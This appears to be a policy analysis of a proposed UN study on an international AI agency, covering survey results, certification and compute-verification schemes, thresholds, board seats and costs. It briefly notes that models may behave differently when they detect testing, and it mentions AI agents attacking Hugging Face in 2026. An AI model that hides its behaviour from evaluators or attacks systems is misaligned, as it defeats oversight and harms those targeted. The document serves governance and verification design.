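| Verification | National institutes, by agreement with companies | Results that rival governments accept |
| Emergency convening | Security Council, US-China incident channel | An agreed trigger, and warnings for other countries |
| Sharing of benefits | UN development bodies, WAICO | Reliable money and access to computing power |

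Research assessment is the weakest reason for a new agency, since two international reports already cover it. The clearest gaps are in certification and emergency convening.

The academic proposals are less independent of each other than they might appear. Trager helped write two of the proposals already mentioned and led a third, on certification. Villalobos sat on the Council of Presidents' panel that asked for the feasibility study. The committee should therefore also commission work from people who have never proposed an agency.

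### The Millennium Project's survey

Glenn's organisation, the Millennium Project, has already asked people which kind of institution they would prefer. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes its online survey, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline, a method called a real-time Delphi. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question.

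They rated how effective five models of global governance would be.

| Model | Rated high or very high | Rated low or very low | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 90 | 35 | 179 |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks for other UN bodies | 85 | 45 | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 | 46 | 187 |
| Most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 | 64 | 180 |
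| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 | 49 | 190 |

The Millennium Project reports favourable ratings of 51, 47, 45, 42 and 41 per cent, in the order of the table. The first two figures are sums of rounded percentages. Calculated from the counts, they are about 50 and 46 per cent.

These results provide little support for a UN agency in particular. Only one more person rated it highly than did so for a decentralised system with no agency in charge, and slightly more people rated the decentralised system at all. The top and bottom models are ten points apart, a small gap for a sample of this kind. The Millennium Project recruited people through its own branches and contacts, so the results can't be generalised to experts or the public. Of those who gave their gender, 76 per cent were men. The answers also date from 2023, before any of the AI incidents that prompted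 the 2026 appeals.

The wording of the questionnaire was a bigger problem. Participants had to say which features a UN AGI agency should have before they reached the five models, so the wording presupposed that the agency would exist. In the Millennium Project's design, the agency would certify each country's procedures for licensing AGI. The most popular feature, rated 9 or 10 out of 10 by 70 per cent of participants, was a way for people or automatic systems to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Only 29 per cent gave such a score to continuous auditing through software built into every AGI, yet the summary for policymakers includes it among the proposed rules for developers. In another question, 60 per cent gave top marks to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. One participant objected that the laws are a fictional device whose failures Asimov himself mocked.

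The comments are more useful than the ratings, and a study committee could reasonably start from them rather than the percentages. One participant observed that international bodies had struggled to control landmines and drugs, which inspectors can at least see, and expected AGI to be much harder to control. Another recommended copying civil aviation, where countries license and inspect under their own rules and the UN coordinates them.

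### Whether anyone can check compliance

Trager and colleagues (2023) developed the aviation idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international organisation that would certify states whose AI rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. National regulators would license and inspect the developers in their own countries. Participating states would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips and other inputs for AI.

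This would need far fewer inspectors than visiting every company, and no foreign official would have to handle a model. But the scheme relies mainly on the trade ban, which would be very expensive for the other states to enforce without the United States. A government could also pass good laws and quietly ignore violations by a company it favours.

Checking the companies themselves requires technical methods. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Authorities would track advanced chips from the factory so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. The chips would occasionally save a small record of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of the training, and inspectors could check it by picking a saved record and having part of the run repeated.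 A record that matched no declared run would point to a hidden one.

The method could show how much computing power a developer used and for which declared run, but not whether the finished model was safe. It would also miss chips that lacked the feature or were not tracked.

The committee could run a trial, which would be more useful here than a literature review. A member state could lend it a small data centre, where one team would train several models, some of them in breach of a limit invented for the exercise. A second team, with only the access a treaty might allow, would try to find the breaches. Governments would then know how many breaches the second team had missed and how many compliant training runs it had wrongly reported. The trial would not show whether a country could hide an entire data centre, so intelligence officials would still have to judge that.

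A smaller proposal relies on cooperation instead of treaty powers. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, suggested in July 2026 that the UN begin with a small unit for evaluating AI models. It would use existing UN facilities, such as the International Computing Centre. Companies would extend their voluntary testing agreements with Britain and the United States to include the unit. Accascina asked why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance as those two countries.

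His unit could begin without a treaty, and companies might like a certificate that more governments trust. But it would serve every UN member, so the American government may well object to its companies showing unreleased models to an office that also answers to China and Russia. The committee could ask the companies and the British and American testing institutes about this.

### Thresholds, seats and the legal route

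The September appeal sets no capability thresholds, so the experts would have to suggest some. The simplest kind is based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Regulators can estimate that number before a model is finished, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. A threshold based on tested abilities would track the danger more closely, but models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

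Heavy computing use could trigger a test, and a worrying result could trigger a meeting of governments. The experts could check each candidate threshold by applying it to the main models released since 2023 and counting the meetings it would have caused. If there would have been one every fortnight, governments would soon stop coming. A threshold that would have caused no meeting before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably too high.

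Morse and colleagues point to the IAEA's 35-state board and the International Civil Aviation Organization's 36-state council as models for the agency's governing board. The aviation council reserves seats for the leading states in air transport, for states that provide important facilities for it, and for regional balance. An AI agency could likewise reserve seats for states with leading developers, for suppliers of chips or data centres, and for each region. If decisions required two-thirds of 36 seats, it would take 13 states to block one, so eight seats for leading AI states would give them influence without a veto.

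The experts should settle the legal route last, because it depends on what the agency will do. A General Assembly resolution is enough for an office that assesses research or trains officials, but inspecting companies or certifying governments would need a treaty. A few pages of draft articles for each remaining option, including the ratifications it requires, would help governments see what they would be accepting.

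### What the study and an agency would cost

An illustrative budget of $6 million could pay for 16 staff for a year ($3.2 million); the verification trial ($1.2 million); meetings and travel, including for experts from poorer members ($0.8 million); legal and financial papers ($0.4 million); and translation and unexpected costs ($0.4 million).

The states could divide the study's $6 million cost in proportion to their UN assessment rates. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The rates are based on national income, with reductions for countries that have heavy debts or low income per person. The rates of the first 20 signatories of the September appeal add up to 17.853 per cent. Germany's rate is 5.692 per cent, so it would pay 5.692 ÷ 17.853, or 31.9 per cent of the cost,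 which is about $1.9 million.

| Country | UN rate (%) | Payment ($) | Country | UN rate (%) | Payment ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.692 | 1,913,000 | Ireland | 0.472 | 159,000 |
| Canada | 2.543 | 855,000 | Finland | 0.386 | 130,000 |
| Australia | 2.040 | 686,000 | South Africa | 0.251 | 84,000 |
| Spain | 1.895 | 637,000 | Kazakhstan | 0.131 | 44,000 |
| Netherlands | 1.298 | 436,000 | Bahrain | 0.050 | 17,000 |
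| Türkiye | 0.685 | 230,000 | Latvia | 0.050 | 17,000 |
| Norway | 0.653 | 219,000 | Estonia | 0.045 | 15,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.574 | 193,000 | Kenya | 0.037 | 12,000 |
| Denmark | 0.531 | 178,000 | Iceland | 0.035 | 12,000 |
| Singapore | 0.479 | 161,000 | Moldova | 0.006 | 2,000 |

The first five countries in the left-hand column would pay three-quarters of the cost. If Germany dropped out, each other member's bill would rise by 47 per cent, so the members should pay in full at the start. If Britain and France joined, Germany's share would fall to about $1.33 million. The European Commission also signed the appeal but has no UN rate, so it could make a voluntary contribution.

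If the regular UN budget funded the study, the United States would owe 22 per cent of the $6 million, or $1.32 million, even though it opposes the study. This is another reason for the willing states to pay for it themselves.

The $6 million study would be cheap compared with any of the usual models for an agency. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) proposed a regular IAEA budget of €442.1 million for 2026, so $6 million is a little over 1 per cent of that. IRENA's core budget for 2024 and 2025 was $64.8 million, and the study would cost less than a fifth of one year's share. The UN's climate panel is closer in size. Its trust fund usually budgets around 10 million Swiss francs a year, but that doesn't cover its authors, who work unpaid, or the staff some governments provide separately.

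The cost of an agency would depend mainly on whether it carries out inspections. Nuclear verification takes €171.4 million of the IAEA's operational budget, or 39 per cent. An AI agency whose only job was to certify governments might manage with 100 specialists. At an assumed $300,000 each, including offices and travel, it would need $30 million a year, about as much as IRENA. If it tested frontier models itself, it would also have to pay for computing power and compete with AI companies for staff.

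The IAEA's members rejected a proposed increase to cover inflation and cut €51 million from the budget plan for 2026 and 2027, even though the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. An AI agency could easily have more models to check every year on the same budget. The study should therefore estimate costs for ten years and identify which tasks the agency would cut first if money ran short.

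### Delay, bias and ageing

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch demands that governments enforce the laws they already have, and the committee's members can do so while the study is under way. The risk is that ministers cite the study as a reason to wait. The mandate could include a promise not to do this, but nobody could enforce it. A fixed closing date would help more, and so would early results that governments can use independently of the rest of the study, such as a common definition of a serious AI incident by May.

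Sceptics could also fairly suspect that a group of states drawn mostly from the September appeal would recommend the institution they had asked for. The committee can reduce this risk by publishing its criteria before it sees the evidence. For example, it could commit to recommending inspections only if the second team in the trial finds at least nine out of ten breaches, and a new organisation only if no existing body could do the same work. It could also pay a separate group to write the best case against an agency and publish it in full. These steps would not satisfy a government that objects to the question being asked at all, as the United States probably would.

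AI will change while the experts write. Morse and colleagues wanted working groups to update their reports after six months, so the timetable includes an update in June 2028. The experts could also put everything about current models in a separate annex and state their main findings as conditions, such as how quickly evaluators would have to detect a dangerous ability for a meeting of governments to be useful. The chapters on seats, costs and treaty terms should stay current longer.
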